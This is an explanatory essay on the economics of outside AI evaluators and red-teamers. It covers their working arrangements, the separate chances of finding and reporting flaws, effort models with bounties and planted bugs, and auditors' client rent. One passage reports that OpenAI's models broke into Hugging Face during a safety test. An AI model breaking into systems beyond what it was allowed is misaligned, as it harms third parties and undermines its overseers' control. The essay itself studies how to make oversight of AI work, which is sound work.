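# Incentives and effort of outside AI auditors and red-teamers

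## Who outside evaluators are and why their effort is hard to see

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that examines an AI developer's systems or practices without being the developer's employee. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic bring in outside evaluators to learn what a new model can do and whether its safeguards work. The term covers auditors, who check a company's claims and conduct against a standard, and red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave to expose its flaws. It also covers embedded evaluators, who temporarily work inside a developer's offices or computer systems.

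Most of the daily work is testing. Evaluators give a model questions or staged situations and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure ability in a field such as hacking or biology, and others check for behavior nobody asked for, such as lying. Some evaluators assess the company's safety procedures instead of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says outside evaluators can confirm that in-house tests support the company's conclusions, test the same safety claims by other methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

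In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" in a more demanding sense, to mean verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that this kind of auditing did not yet exist for the most advanced AI, although they counted one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

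### Working arrangements

A handful of small nonprofits employ evaluators on salaries that do not depend on how many flaws they find. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50, and that of Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, at 15 to 20. METR states that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies give it free access to models and tokens, the units in which developers meter use. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

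Commercial firms also pay salaries, but they depend on fees and have to win the next contract. EquiStamp is a small company of this type. Faculty is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, a much larger company that has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Some commercial evaluators also work with governments. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a partnership in which the company and the US government's AI institute develop tests together and the company runs them for developers who volunteer.

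Part-time experts come in for days or weeks. This lets a developer have a biosecurity specialist or a professional hacker probe one model without keeping them on staff all year, which the Frontier Model Forum names as a main advantage of outside help. Experts paid by the day or by the job receive a flat fee, which does not depend on what they find.

Bounty hunters and contest entrants are paid by results. A bounty programme invites many people to look for flaws and pays for each valid one, usually more for serious ones. A contest runs for a set period and offers prizes. In both, someone can search for weeks and earn nothing.

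Government testers are paid with public money rather than developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has substantially smaller resources. Both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. They still depend on developers' goodwill, because companies take part in such testing voluntarily.

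### Who relies on whom

Four parties have a stake in an evaluation: the evaluator, the developer, whoever pays for it, and the public that relies on the report. "The public" here includes investors, insurers and legislators as well as the people who use the model. The payer may be a charitable donor or a government, but it is often the developer, which stands to lose from a bad result.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort possible auditors by their distance from the developer. The developer's own staff are closest, then outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and finally public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. They say the most independent auditors may be slower and less efficient than private ones. The middle group does most current AI evaluation. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level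 access in AI safety push*, experts question evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. Developers also have a large say over the timing, scope and publication of the work, under contracts whose terms are rarely public.

The four parties therefore know different things. The evaluator knows how hard she looked and what she found. The developer can count her days on site and her queries to the model. The public sees a report, or sometimes only a few lines in the system card that a developer publishes with a new model.

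### What a clean report can mean

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator for two weeks to find out whether a new model can be prompted to help someone make a dangerous virus. The evaluator reports no serious weakness. The published sentence would be the same if the safeguards were sound, if the evaluator had tried forty obvious requests and stopped after the model refused them all, or if she had got past the safeguards on the ninth day and left that out because she wanted another contract.

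Accountants faced this problem long ago. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions of audit quality, which researchers find hard to define. The definition is useful here because it requires both discovery and reporting. Let *d* be the chance that an evaluator finds a flaw that exists, and *r* the chance that she reports it if she finds it. The chance that the flaw reaches the reader is then *d* × *r*.

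Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the model does or doesn't have a serious flaw, and the evaluator never reports a flaw that isn't there. After a clean report, the chance that the model has a serious flaw is (1 − *dr*) / (2 − *dr*).

| Evaluator | Chance of finding (*d*) | Chance of reporting (*r*) | Chance that the flaw reaches the reader | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
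| Thorough and frank | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 16% |
| Careless and frank | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Thorough and discreet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 45% |

A clean report from the thorough and frank evaluator lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 16%. Clean reports from the other two barely lower it, and by the same amount, so the reader cannot tell from the report whether the evaluator failed to find flaws or failed to report them. These failures have different remedies. More days and better pay for searching may raise *d* without changing *r*, while a firm right to publish may do the reverse. The following sections therefore treat finding and reporting separately.

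Separating the chance of finding a flaw from the chance of reporting it is a simplification. A model can have many flaws of varying severity, and a report can mention a flaw but play it down, which counts here as a failure to report. The two chances can also affect each other, because an evaluator who would rather not deliver bad news can avoid looking too closely, which is safer than hiding what they find.

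A correct conclusion is poor evidence that an evaluator did the work, as financial auditing shows. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) finds that auditors' opinions on American company accounts are very accurate, even though the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, reported deficiencies in 46% of its inspections. Both can be true if most accounts contained no serious errors to begin with, because an auditor who does little work on sound accounts still reaches the right opinion. Aobdia therefore prefers to measure auditors' work by the inspectors' findings, which concern what the audit team did and are not distorted by the quality of the client's bookkeeping.

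Readers of AI evaluations have less evidence to judge them by. Nobody knows what share of advanced models is free of serious flaws, so readers can't point to a good industry track record as a reason to believe a clean report. Brundage and colleagues add that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. In January 2026 they were still urging policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American accounting board.

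### Effort, earnings and ties

Effort here means the time and care that an evaluator puts into looking for flaws. The payer and the public mostly cannot observe it, so the evaluator is tempted to do less than the payer paid for. Economists call this temptation moral hazard. Even an honest evaluator can feel it, for example in the last three days of a two-week job, when the work is tedious, the obvious attacks have all failed, and nobody will know if they spend the time on something else.

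The temptation to stop searching depends partly on the evaluator's outside earnings, meaning what they could earn by spending the same hours on other work. A skilled hacker whom banks would pay for those three days gives up more by continuing to search than a student does.

Adverse selection is the tendency of an offer to attract the wrong people when whoever makes it cannot observe their ability or intentions. For example, a modest flat fee with no check on the work may look poor to a skilled hacker but excellent to someone who plans to do very little.

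An evaluator is independent if she has no ties that would make her look less hard or report less than she found. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several such ties: heavy reliance on one company's contracts, shares in the developer, bonuses linked to its financial results, and the prospect of a later job there. Reliance on repeat contracts creates a client rent, economists' term for the future profit an evaluator expects from keeping a client and loses if the client leaves. Movement of staff between evaluators and developers is called the revolving door. The developers accept that some of these ties compromise independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. An independent evaluator can still be lazy or lack the skill the work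 requires.

### How much of the effort shows

Time is the easiest part of effort to check, when evaluators disclose it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release in September 2026. It got four and narrowed its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that calls for evaluators to publish their working conditions. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

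Other evaluators describe similar conditions in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some complain that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share a single connection and soon hit its usage cap. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that to make one hacking test harder, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

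A short deadline is not moral hazard, since an evaluator may work hard for all four days of a test. But it can lead to the same thin search as an evaluator who makes little effort, and a published count of days reveals only the deadline. It doesn't show how inventive the attempts were, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity.

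AI tools have made it harder to judge evaluators' effort even from the number of days they worked. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Readers learned this only because the investigators chose to include it in their report.

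Later events do not settle how hard an evaluator tried either. Developers keep changing their models, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even expert teams miss new kinds of attack, some of which are discovered only after release, when far more people are trying to break the model. An evaluator whose clean report later proves wrong can therefore nearly always offer an innocent explanation, which will often be true.

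### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until recently outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The incident also made evaluators, until then marginal in the industry, central to a political argument. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. At the end of that month six technology companies promised the White House in a voluntary accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. By mid-November Anthropic had given a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI had named four organisations as embedded assessors. Critics in Boise State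 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the terms of OpenAI's arrangement much too narrow.

Legislators have also begun to rely on outside evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to undergo it, at least where they can find qualified assessors. Such assessors may be scarce, since Brundage and colleagues estimated at the start of the year that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on the most advanced AI. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody has settled how to fund evaluators or whom they should report to. For now they depend on access that companies can withdraw, so, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios, "you have to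 stay on their good side."

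## Theory of effort: ability, outside earnings and who accepts the job

Economists treat hired work of this kind as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays for the work and an agent does it with little stake of her own in the result. AI evaluation involves both moral hazard and adverse selection. Each has a long literature, but Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) point out in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that economists have studied the two together far less.

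A small model can cover both problems. In it, the evaluator first accepts or refuses the job, then decides how much unseen effort to put in. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the same two steps to describe AI agents that compete for paid work, but the steps fit human workers equally well. All the figures for ability, hours and money in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates of what real evaluators earn or find.

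### How long one evaluator searches

Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and the evaluator will report it if she finds it. Call her ability *a*. If she works *h* hours, her chance of finding the flaw is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*ah*).

With *a* = 0.05, she has about a 5% chance of finding the flaw in one hour, 63% in 20 hours and 86% in 40 hours. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, since it only helps if she hasn't found the flaw already. If she kept going until she found it, she would need 1/*a* hours on average, or 20 here.

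A find is worth *V* to her. *V* covers the boost to her reputation and any bounty, and it is smaller if she fears that bad news will cost her the client. An hour of searching costs her *w*, her outside earnings. She sets her hours in advance, as a contractor blocks out days in a calendar, and she picks the *h* that makes

*V*(1 − exp(−*ah*)) − *wh*

as large as possible. A flat fee does not appear in this expression, because once she has accepted the job she collects the fee whatever she does.

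One more hour raises her expected reward by *aV* exp(−*ah*). This starts at *aV* for the first moment of work and shrinks from there. She stops when it has fallen to *w*, which gives

*h*\* = ln(*aV*/*w*) / *a* and *P*\* = 1 − *w*/(*aV*).

If *aV* is no greater than *w*, even the first hour costs more than it brings in, and she does nothing.

The second formula is easier to read as *P*\* = 1 − (*w*/*a*)/*V*. Here *w*/*a* is what she would give up in outside earnings over the average time it takes her to find the flaw. She searches only if *V*, the value of a find to her, is greater than that, and her chance of missing the flaw is then (*w*/*a*)/*V*. Ability and outside earnings therefore affect her chance of finding the flaw only through their ratio. Someone who is twice as good at finding flaws and earns twice as much elsewhere will find the flaw just as often, in half the hours.

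Whether more skilled evaluators are more likely to find flaws depends on how steeply outside pay rises with skill. If pay rises more slowly than the ability to find flaws, the most skilled evaluators are the most likely to find them. If pay rises faster, as it may for specialists whom banks and AI developers compete to hire, and nobody checks on the evaluators, the most skilled are the least likely to find flaws.

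### Two candidates for the same job

Suppose a find is worth *V* = $4,000 in reputation and there is no bounty. Person A has ability 0.05 and could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. Person B has ability 0.10, but his other clients pay him $400 an hour.

For A, *aV* is $200, twice her hourly earnings. She works ln(2)/0.05, or about 14 hours, and finds the flaw half the time. For B, *aV* is $400, exactly what another client would pay him per hour. Searching only breaks even at first and then loses money, so he takes the flat fee and does no work. His effort is exactly zero partly because the example uses round numbers. If a find were worth $4,400 to him, he would still search for only about an hour and find the flaw 9% of the time.

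Now suppose the payer enforces 20 hours of work for a fee of $4,000. A gives up $2,000 in other earnings and has a 63% chance of earning the $4,000 reward for a find, so she expects to come out about $4,500 ahead and accepts. B would give up $8,000, but his fee and expected reward add up to about $7,460, so he refuses. In general, an evaluator accepts *H* enforced hours only if the fee is at least *wH* − *V*(1 − exp(−*aH*)). For the 20 hours, B needs a fee of about $4,540, and A would do the work without a fee.

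A bounty works differently because it adds to *V*, the value of a find. An $8,000 bounty on top of the reputational gain makes a find worth $12,000 to both A and B. Without anyone tracking hours, A's chance of finding the flaw rises to 0.83 and B's to 0.67.

| Offer | Person A (*a* = 0.05, *w* = $100) | Person B (*a* = 0.10, *w* = $400) |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 fee, hours unchecked | Accepts, works 14 hours, finds the flaw 50% of the time | Accepts, works 0 hours, never finds it |
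| $4,000 fee, 20 hours enforced | Accepts, finds it 63% of the time | Refuses |
| $4,600 fee, 20 hours enforced | Accepts, finds it 63% of the time | Accepts, finds it 86% of the time |
| No fee, $8,000 bounty, hours unchecked | Works 36 hours, finds it 83% of the time | Works 11 hours, finds it 67% of the time |

Even with the bounty, B finds the flaw less often than A, although he is the better searcher per hour. In the table, he outperforms her only under the offer that pays enough for him to accept and ensures that he works the hours he is paid for.

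Hours alone are a poor guide to the quality of a search. If A became as able as B but still earned $100 an hour, the bounty would lead her to search for 25 hours instead of 36, but her chance of finding the flaw would rise to 92%.

### Who accepts unchecked work, and who refuses checked work

The table contains two different selection problems, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

When nobody checks the hours, everyone accepts. B is paid without doing the work, and may also value a title such as "external safety adviser". Part-time oversight is vulnerable to this problem because people do it alongside a main job, and those with the most impressive main jobs give up the most by spending an afternoon on it. The average chance of finding the flaw is 25% if the payer picks at random between A and B, but zero if the payer reasonably chooses the candidate with the more distinguished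 record.

When the payer checks hours, B no longer applies. The average result rises from 25% to 63%, but B could have reached 86%. A payer who sees only the applicants may conclude that no first-rate experts want the work, when the offer was about $540 too low for B.

So monitoring alone may not help a payer who suspects that outside experts are making little effort. It works if there are enough people like A. But if only people like B can find the flaw, nobody who can find it will take the job with monitoring at the old fee, so the payer has to raise the fee when monitoring starts.

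The payer can also let candidates choose between contracts, which economists call offering a menu. Suppose each candidate can take either $4,000 for 20 enforced hours or a $5,000 bounty with no checks. A expects to be about $4,530 better off with the fee and $3,990 with the bounty, so she takes the fee. B would lose money on the fee but expects to gain about $1,760 from the bounty, so B takes the bounty. The payer hires both without needing to know which is which. A then finds the flaw 63% of the time and B 56%.

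These numbers were easy to choose because the model has two candidates and the payer knows what both are like in general. Guruganesh and colleagues show that a computer can find the best contract efficiently when the payer knows the agent's type. But if the agent may be one of many types, no efficient method can find the best contract or menu of contracts, or even get arbitrarily close to it, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. The simplest kind of contract pays the agent a fixed share of the payer's reward. In the worst case, its profit falls short of what a fully informed payer could achieve by a factor that grows with the number of actions open to the agent, and more slowly with the number of types. A funder designing a scheme for a varied pool of evaluators therefore has good reason to test it on a small scale before relying on the calculations.

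### Safer systems and crowded contests

We have assumed so far that the flaw exists. Now let *q* be the probability that it does. A search can pay off only if the flaw exists, so the evaluator acts as if finding it were worth *qV*, and the formulas become *h*\* = ln(*qaV*/*w*)/*a* and *P*\* = 1 − *w*/(*qaV*). As the system gets safer, *q* falls and so does her effort. With the $8,000 bounty, the two candidates respond as follows.

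| Chance that a flaw exists (*q*) | A's hours | A's chance of finding it if it exists | B's hours | B's chance of finding it if it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 83% | 11 | 67% |
| 50% | 22 | 67% | 4 | 33% |
| 25% | 8 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The chance that a flaw exists and A misses it is *q* × *w*/(*qaV*). The *q* cancels, leaving *w*/(*aV*), which is 17% in each of the first three rows of the table. If the developer halves the chance of a flaw, A cuts her search by just enough to keep the risk of a missed flaw the same. A safer system lowers that risk only once she has stopped searching altogether.

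The exact cancellation depends on her setting her hours in advance, which bug hunters often don't do. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of bounty programmes, models a searcher who bears a cost at every step and may stop at any time. Such an evaluator quits as soon as she finds the flaw, and the longer she searches without finding one, the more she doubts it exists. For example, without the bounty, and when she thinks a flaw is 80% likely, A works 9 hours if she must fix her hours beforehand, and finds the flaw 38% of the time. If she can reconsider as she goes, she works for up to 28 hours before she is too doubtful to continue, and finds it 75% of the time. She is willing to search longer because she no longer risks working on after the flaw has turned up. In both versions, she starts only if *qaV* is greater than *w*, and she searches less as *q* falls.

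Competition lowers the value of a search in much the same way. In a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, presented in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) and revisited in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a software company chooses its bounties and release date, and expert and non-expert hackers then decide how hard to search. The company pays only for the first valid report of each bug, so a hacker's chance of payment depends on everyone else's effort. If A thinks a rival has an even chance of finding the flaw first, she cuts her search from 36 hours to 22, exactly as she would if the flaw were half as likely to exist. Non-experts in the model look only for minor bugs, because severe ones would take them too much effort. Experts may look for both, but *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* describes experts who hunt only severe bugs as more common in practice, based on anecdotal evidence.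 That fits the rule above, since someone with high outside earnings needs a large *V* before the first hour is worthwhile.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) contains the published model closest to the effort model. Each searcher has a private cost, which includes the income they could earn doing something else, and searches only if the expected prize exceeds that cost. More searchers take part when prizes are higher, bugs are easier to find or bugs are more likely to exist. For a system that seems too safe to be worth searching, Gersbach et al. propose planting a bug and offering a prize for it, so that searchers know there is at least one bug to find.

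In the last row of the table, where a real flaw is only 10% likely, a planted flaw can bring A back to work. Suppose the payer plants one that is as hard to find as a real one and offers $4,000 for it. A search is now worth $1,200 for the possible real flaw plus $4,000 for the planted one. She works 19 hours and has a 62% chance of finding a real flaw if one exists. The payer could have drawn the same effort by raising the ordinary bounty from $8,000 to $48,000. The expected cost is the same, about $2,950, because the payer would rarely have to pay the larger prize. But a payer who promises $48,000 must have it available, while the planted flaw needs a budget of $12,000. Gersbach and colleagues find more generally that planting a bug helps when the budget is small, when the organisation places a high value on finding real bugs, or when real bugs are likely to exist, so that extra searchers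 have something useful to find.

They also conclude that one planted bug is enough and that it should be as easy as possible to find. This follows from their assumption that people either search at a fixed cost or stay away. But when evaluators choose how long to search, a planted bug that takes ten minutes to find motivates only ten minutes of work. To motivate a long search, it has to be about as hard to find as a real bug.

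In Gersbach and colleagues' analysis of large public programmes, only the people with the lowest costs, whom they call the people with the highest ability, take part as the crowd grows. But a low cost may mean that someone works fast, or it may mean that nobody else is offering to pay for their time. An open contest could therefore fill with highly skilled searchers or with people who have no other paid work. We can't tell which from the theory alone, but contest records offer some evidence.

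### Reputation over a career

*V* was the same for everyone in these examples. In practice, a find is worth more to some people than to others, mainly because some already have more of a reputation.

The standard account is Bengt Holmstrom's 1999 article "Managerial Incentive Problems". At the start nobody, including the worker, knows how talented she is. Employers see her results, which depend on her talent, effort and luck, and base her future pay on what they infer about her talent. She therefore works hard to look talented, even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so if she slacked off, they would mistake her weaker results for a lack of talent. As her record lengthens, each new result changes their opinion less and the incentive fades. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the article and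 found its results qualitatively unchanged.

In the effort model, this means *V* falls over a career while *w* tends to rise. Suppose a find is worth $8,000 to A when she is new to the field. She works 28 hours and finds the flaw three times in four. Ten years later everyone knows how good she is, so one more find is worth only $2,000 to her. Even at her old rate of $100 an hour, she would now spend no time looking. A payer who wants unsupervised effort may therefore do better with a promising newcomer than with the most prestigious auditor.

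Holmstrom's mechanism needs results that people in the market can observe, and AI evaluation supplies few of them. Finding a flaw helps an evaluator's reputation, but a clean report reveals little, for the reasons given earlier, so an idle evaluator's reputation mostly stays the same. It suffers only if the flaw surfaces later and people blame her for missing it. Let *s* be the chance of that and *L* the money she would lose. By finding the flaw she gains *V* and also avoids an expected loss of *sL*, so *V* + *sL* replaces *V* in the formula for hours. With a 10% chance of losing $20,000, person B, who otherwise would not work, puts in four hours and finds the flaw one time in three.

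But the same threat makes the job less attractive. B would previously have accepted any fee, and now he wants at least $1,600. If *s* is close to zero, as it may be when every missed flaw has an innocent explanation, the threat neither motivates him nor deters him from taking the job.

Concern for reputation can also make a hard-working evaluator too timid about what she claims. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, study an adviser who must decide whether to recommend a risky project. If she recommends it and it fails, everybody sees the failure, whereas nobody learns what the organisation missed when she stays silent. She therefore holds back projects that the organisation would want, even though she shares its aims and is not averse to risk. A red-teamer who sees a model do something odd and is 60% sure that it points to a serious flaw is in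 a similar position, because a false alarm would be publicly linked to her but an unreported suspicion would not be recorded.

Lukyanov and colleagues show that protecting red-teamers whose alarms prove wrong is a cheaper way to get them to speak up than paying a bonus for alarms that prove right. Suppose a red-teamer needs an extra $400 of expected benefit before she will raise an alarm at 60% confidence. A bonus for being right would have to be $667, since she would collect it 60% of the time, and a payment for being wrong would have to be $1,000, since she would collect it 40% of the time. But the payer must make the same offer to everyone who raises an alarm, and most of them are surer than she is. If their average confidence is 80%, the bonus costs the payer $533 per alarm and the protection costs only $200. Most of the bonus money would go to people who would have spoken up anyway.

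The protection need not be cash. Lukyanov and colleagues suggest, among other things, judging advisers by whether a recommendation was defensible when they made it. But their model has no hidden effort, and an evaluator who faces no penalty for a mistaken alarm can skip the tedious work of checking whether an odd result is real. Their result also assumes that the adviser doesn't know her own ability. They cite earlier work by Chen showing that advisers who do know it may recommend too many risky projects instead of too few.

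### When the payer can count only part of the work

The effort model has a single task, and success at it is easy to recognise. An AI evaluation also includes work that is hard to measure, such as looking for kinds of failure nobody has described yet or working out how serious a finding is. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when one worker does both easily measured and hard-to-measure work. In their main example, a school that pays teachers by test scores gives them a reason to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

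This effect can be large enough to stop A from looking for new types of flaw. Suppose she has 20 hours to look for two possible flaws that are equally hard to find, one of a familiar type on the payer's list and one of a type nobody has catalogued. Finding either would be worth $4,000 to her in reputation, so she spends ten hours on each and has a 39% chance of finding each. If the payer then adds an $8,000 bounty for flaws on the list, an extra hour would be equally valuable in either search only if she spent 22 more hours on the familiar type than on the other. She has only 20, so she spends them all on the familiar type. Her chance of finding that flaw rises to 63% and her chance of finding the other falls to zero, but the payer sees only the improvement because it counts only flaws on the list.

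This happens because her time is limited. If she could add hours freely at $100 each, the bounty would lengthen one search and leave the other unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that giving attention to one task makes it harder to give attention to every other task, which fits a two-week test with a fixed end date fairly well.

Their best-known result is that a fixed wage can be the best contract even for a worker who would respond strongly to a bonus. They prove it for a home builder whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. Any reward for punctuality, however small, draws all of the builder's attention away from care, so if the job is worthless without care, it is best to offer no such reward. The proof also assumes that people will do some work without extra pay because they don't mind it. On a fixed wage, such a worker is content to divide her time as the client asks.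 Person B is not, because he loses a client for every hour he spends searching. A flat fee is therefore good for work that is hard to measure only if the evaluator is willing to do some of it without extra pay, or has nothing better to do with the time.

The payer can make that last condition hold. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can strengthen the incentive for a task either by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives. Employers should restrict outside work most where performance is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can be allowed to make personal calls at work, because every call costs him commission, while an official on a fixed salary has no such reason to limit them. They cite research on American electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where each salesperson's sales were hard to measure.

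Exclusive contracts have a large effect on B. Suppose he sells the payer 20 hours and the contract bars him from other paid work during them. His only alternative to searching is then idling, which he values at perhaps $20 an hour. Even in the twentieth hour, searching brings him $54 in expected reward, so he searches for all 20 hours without supervision. The payer only has to make sure that he isn't serving another client, which is far easier than judging how hard he is thinking. The fee must be high enough to replace what he would have earned elsewhere. This is an argument for using embedded and full-time evaluators rather than experts who fit the work in around a busy practice.

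Another solution is to split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, the employer gives one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak ones. For AI testing, that would mean bounties for attacks that plainly succeed or fail, and salaries for people who look for unexpected problems. This works only when the tasks can be given to different people. Speed and carefulness on the same task can't be divided this way, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some jobs are of this kind.

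### People who care about the result

Some people would look for dangerous flaws in AI systems for very little money. Gersbach and colleagues account for them by allowing a searcher's cost to be negative, meaning that she enjoys the search. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) develops a theory of such workers, and its examples include doctors, researchers and soldiers.

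In Besley and Ghatak's model, effort is the probability that a project succeeds, and a worker's effort equals her bonus plus the value she herself places on success, so the two are perfect substitutes. Suppose success is worth 0.5 to the employer. A worker who values it at 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.2 and supplies effort of 0.3. A worker who values it at 0.3 gets a bonus of only 0.1 and supplies effort of 0.4. Among organisations with a mission, those that pay the smallest bonuses may therefore get the most effort. They think this helps explain why for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than nonprofit hospitals do.

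Besley and Ghatak do not prove that low pay screens out unmotivated workers. In their basic model the employer can see how motivated each worker is, and all workers are equally able, so there is nobody to screen out. The effort model can be used to test the idea, since caring about a flaw raises *V* just as a bounty does. Suppose a second version of B would give $8,000 of his own to see the flaw found. If the payer enforces 20 hours, he accepts even without a fee, while the original B refuses anything below about $4,540, so a fee below that amount attracts only the motivated version.

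Low pay screens for motivation only when the job requires people to give something up. If nobody checks the hours, the original B gives up nothing by accepting, so he will take any fee. A charity that pays experts a token sum and trusts them to do the work therefore has no protection against him.

Enforcing hours for a fixed fee also doesn't screen for skill. Person C, for example, has a tenth of A's ability and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. If the fee is $500 for 20 enforced hours, C accepts, and so do A and the motivated B. C has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 86% for the motivated B, so the payer still has to find out who can do the work. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Principal-Agency* that employers commonly use interviews or internships to learn about candidates before settling a contract. In AI testing, a short paid trial on a system with known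 flaws could serve that purpose, and would distinguish C from the others fairly quickly.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers also put in more effort for an employer whose mission they share, so an employer can raise effort by moving its mission towards theirs instead of raising the bonus. An evaluator who cares about public safety may see little point in finding a flaw that the public will never hear about. If so, a right to publish would make her search harder and report more fully, and a confidentiality clause would reduce the effort the developer is paying for. These effects could be reversed for an evaluator who mainly wants the developer to succeed, since she might work hardest on flaws that the company can fix quietly before release.

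Competition from commercial employers limits how far a mission can replace money. Besley and Ghatak find that when profit-making firms grow more productive and compete for scarce staff, mission-driven employers may have to offer larger bonuses to keep people. Their motivated workers still accept smaller bonuses than the commercial sector pays, and the difference equals the value they place on success. When AI developers are bidding for the same specialists, a nonprofit evaluator's pay can lag behind theirs only by that difference before its staff leave.

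## Theory of honest reporting: repeat business and side contracts

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw has to decide whether to report it. Reporting takes little further effort, but she may lose the client by doing so. Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied this choice in financial auditing, where companies also pay for their own audits.

### What a client is worth

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise DeAngelo's 1981 explanation of why a client's threat to leave matters to an auditor. An auditor's first year with a client costs the most, because her staff have to learn how the company works. Rival auditors know that later years will be cheaper, so they bid below cost for the first year to win the later ones, a practice known as lowballing. The winner recovers her loss through later fees that exceed the cost of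 the work. That surplus is called the client rent, and she loses it if the client leaves.

Suppose a developer's first evaluation costs $500,000 to carry out and each later one costs $300,000. If the interest rate is 10% and the developer can switch evaluators freely, competing evaluators will bid about $318,000 for the first job and charge the same every year after that. The winner loses $182,000 in the first year and then earns about $18,000 a year, which is just enough to recover the loss with interest. By the time she finds a flaw, she has already taken the first-year loss, so only the future $18,000 a year can affect whether she reports it.

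With full competition, the client rent is worth no more than the cost of learning the client's systems, but it can be much larger if few rivals are qualified. At a 10% discount rate, a client that brings in $200,000 a year more than it costs to serve, indefinitely, is worth $200,000 / 0.10, or $2 million today.

Simunic and Stein called the explanation mechanistic and pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors learn enough about a client to make later audits much cheaper. But the rest of the argument depends only on the client being worth keeping, whatever the reason.

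### When silence pays

Let *Q* be the client rent, *p* the chance that people later discover she hid the flaw, and *L* everything she would lose if they did. If she reports the flaw and the client leaves, she loses *Q*. If she stays silent, she keeps *Q* but expects to lose *pL*. Silence therefore pays when

*Q* > *pL*.

For the $2 million client and a 5% chance of exposure, the loss has to exceed $40 million to deter her from keeping quiet.

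| Chance of exposure (*p*) | Loss needed to deter silence about a $2 million client |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4 million |
| 20% | $10 million |
| 5% | $40 million |
| 1% | $200 million |

She can't lose more than what she owns plus her future income. If these total $5 million, the threat deters her only when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

The condition assumes that the developer is certain to drop an evaluator who reports a serious flaw. If the chance is only one in four, reporting the flaw costs her $500,000 on average, and a possible loss of $10 million is enough to make her report it. A developer with a record of rehiring evaluators who report such flaws can therefore expect more honest reports.

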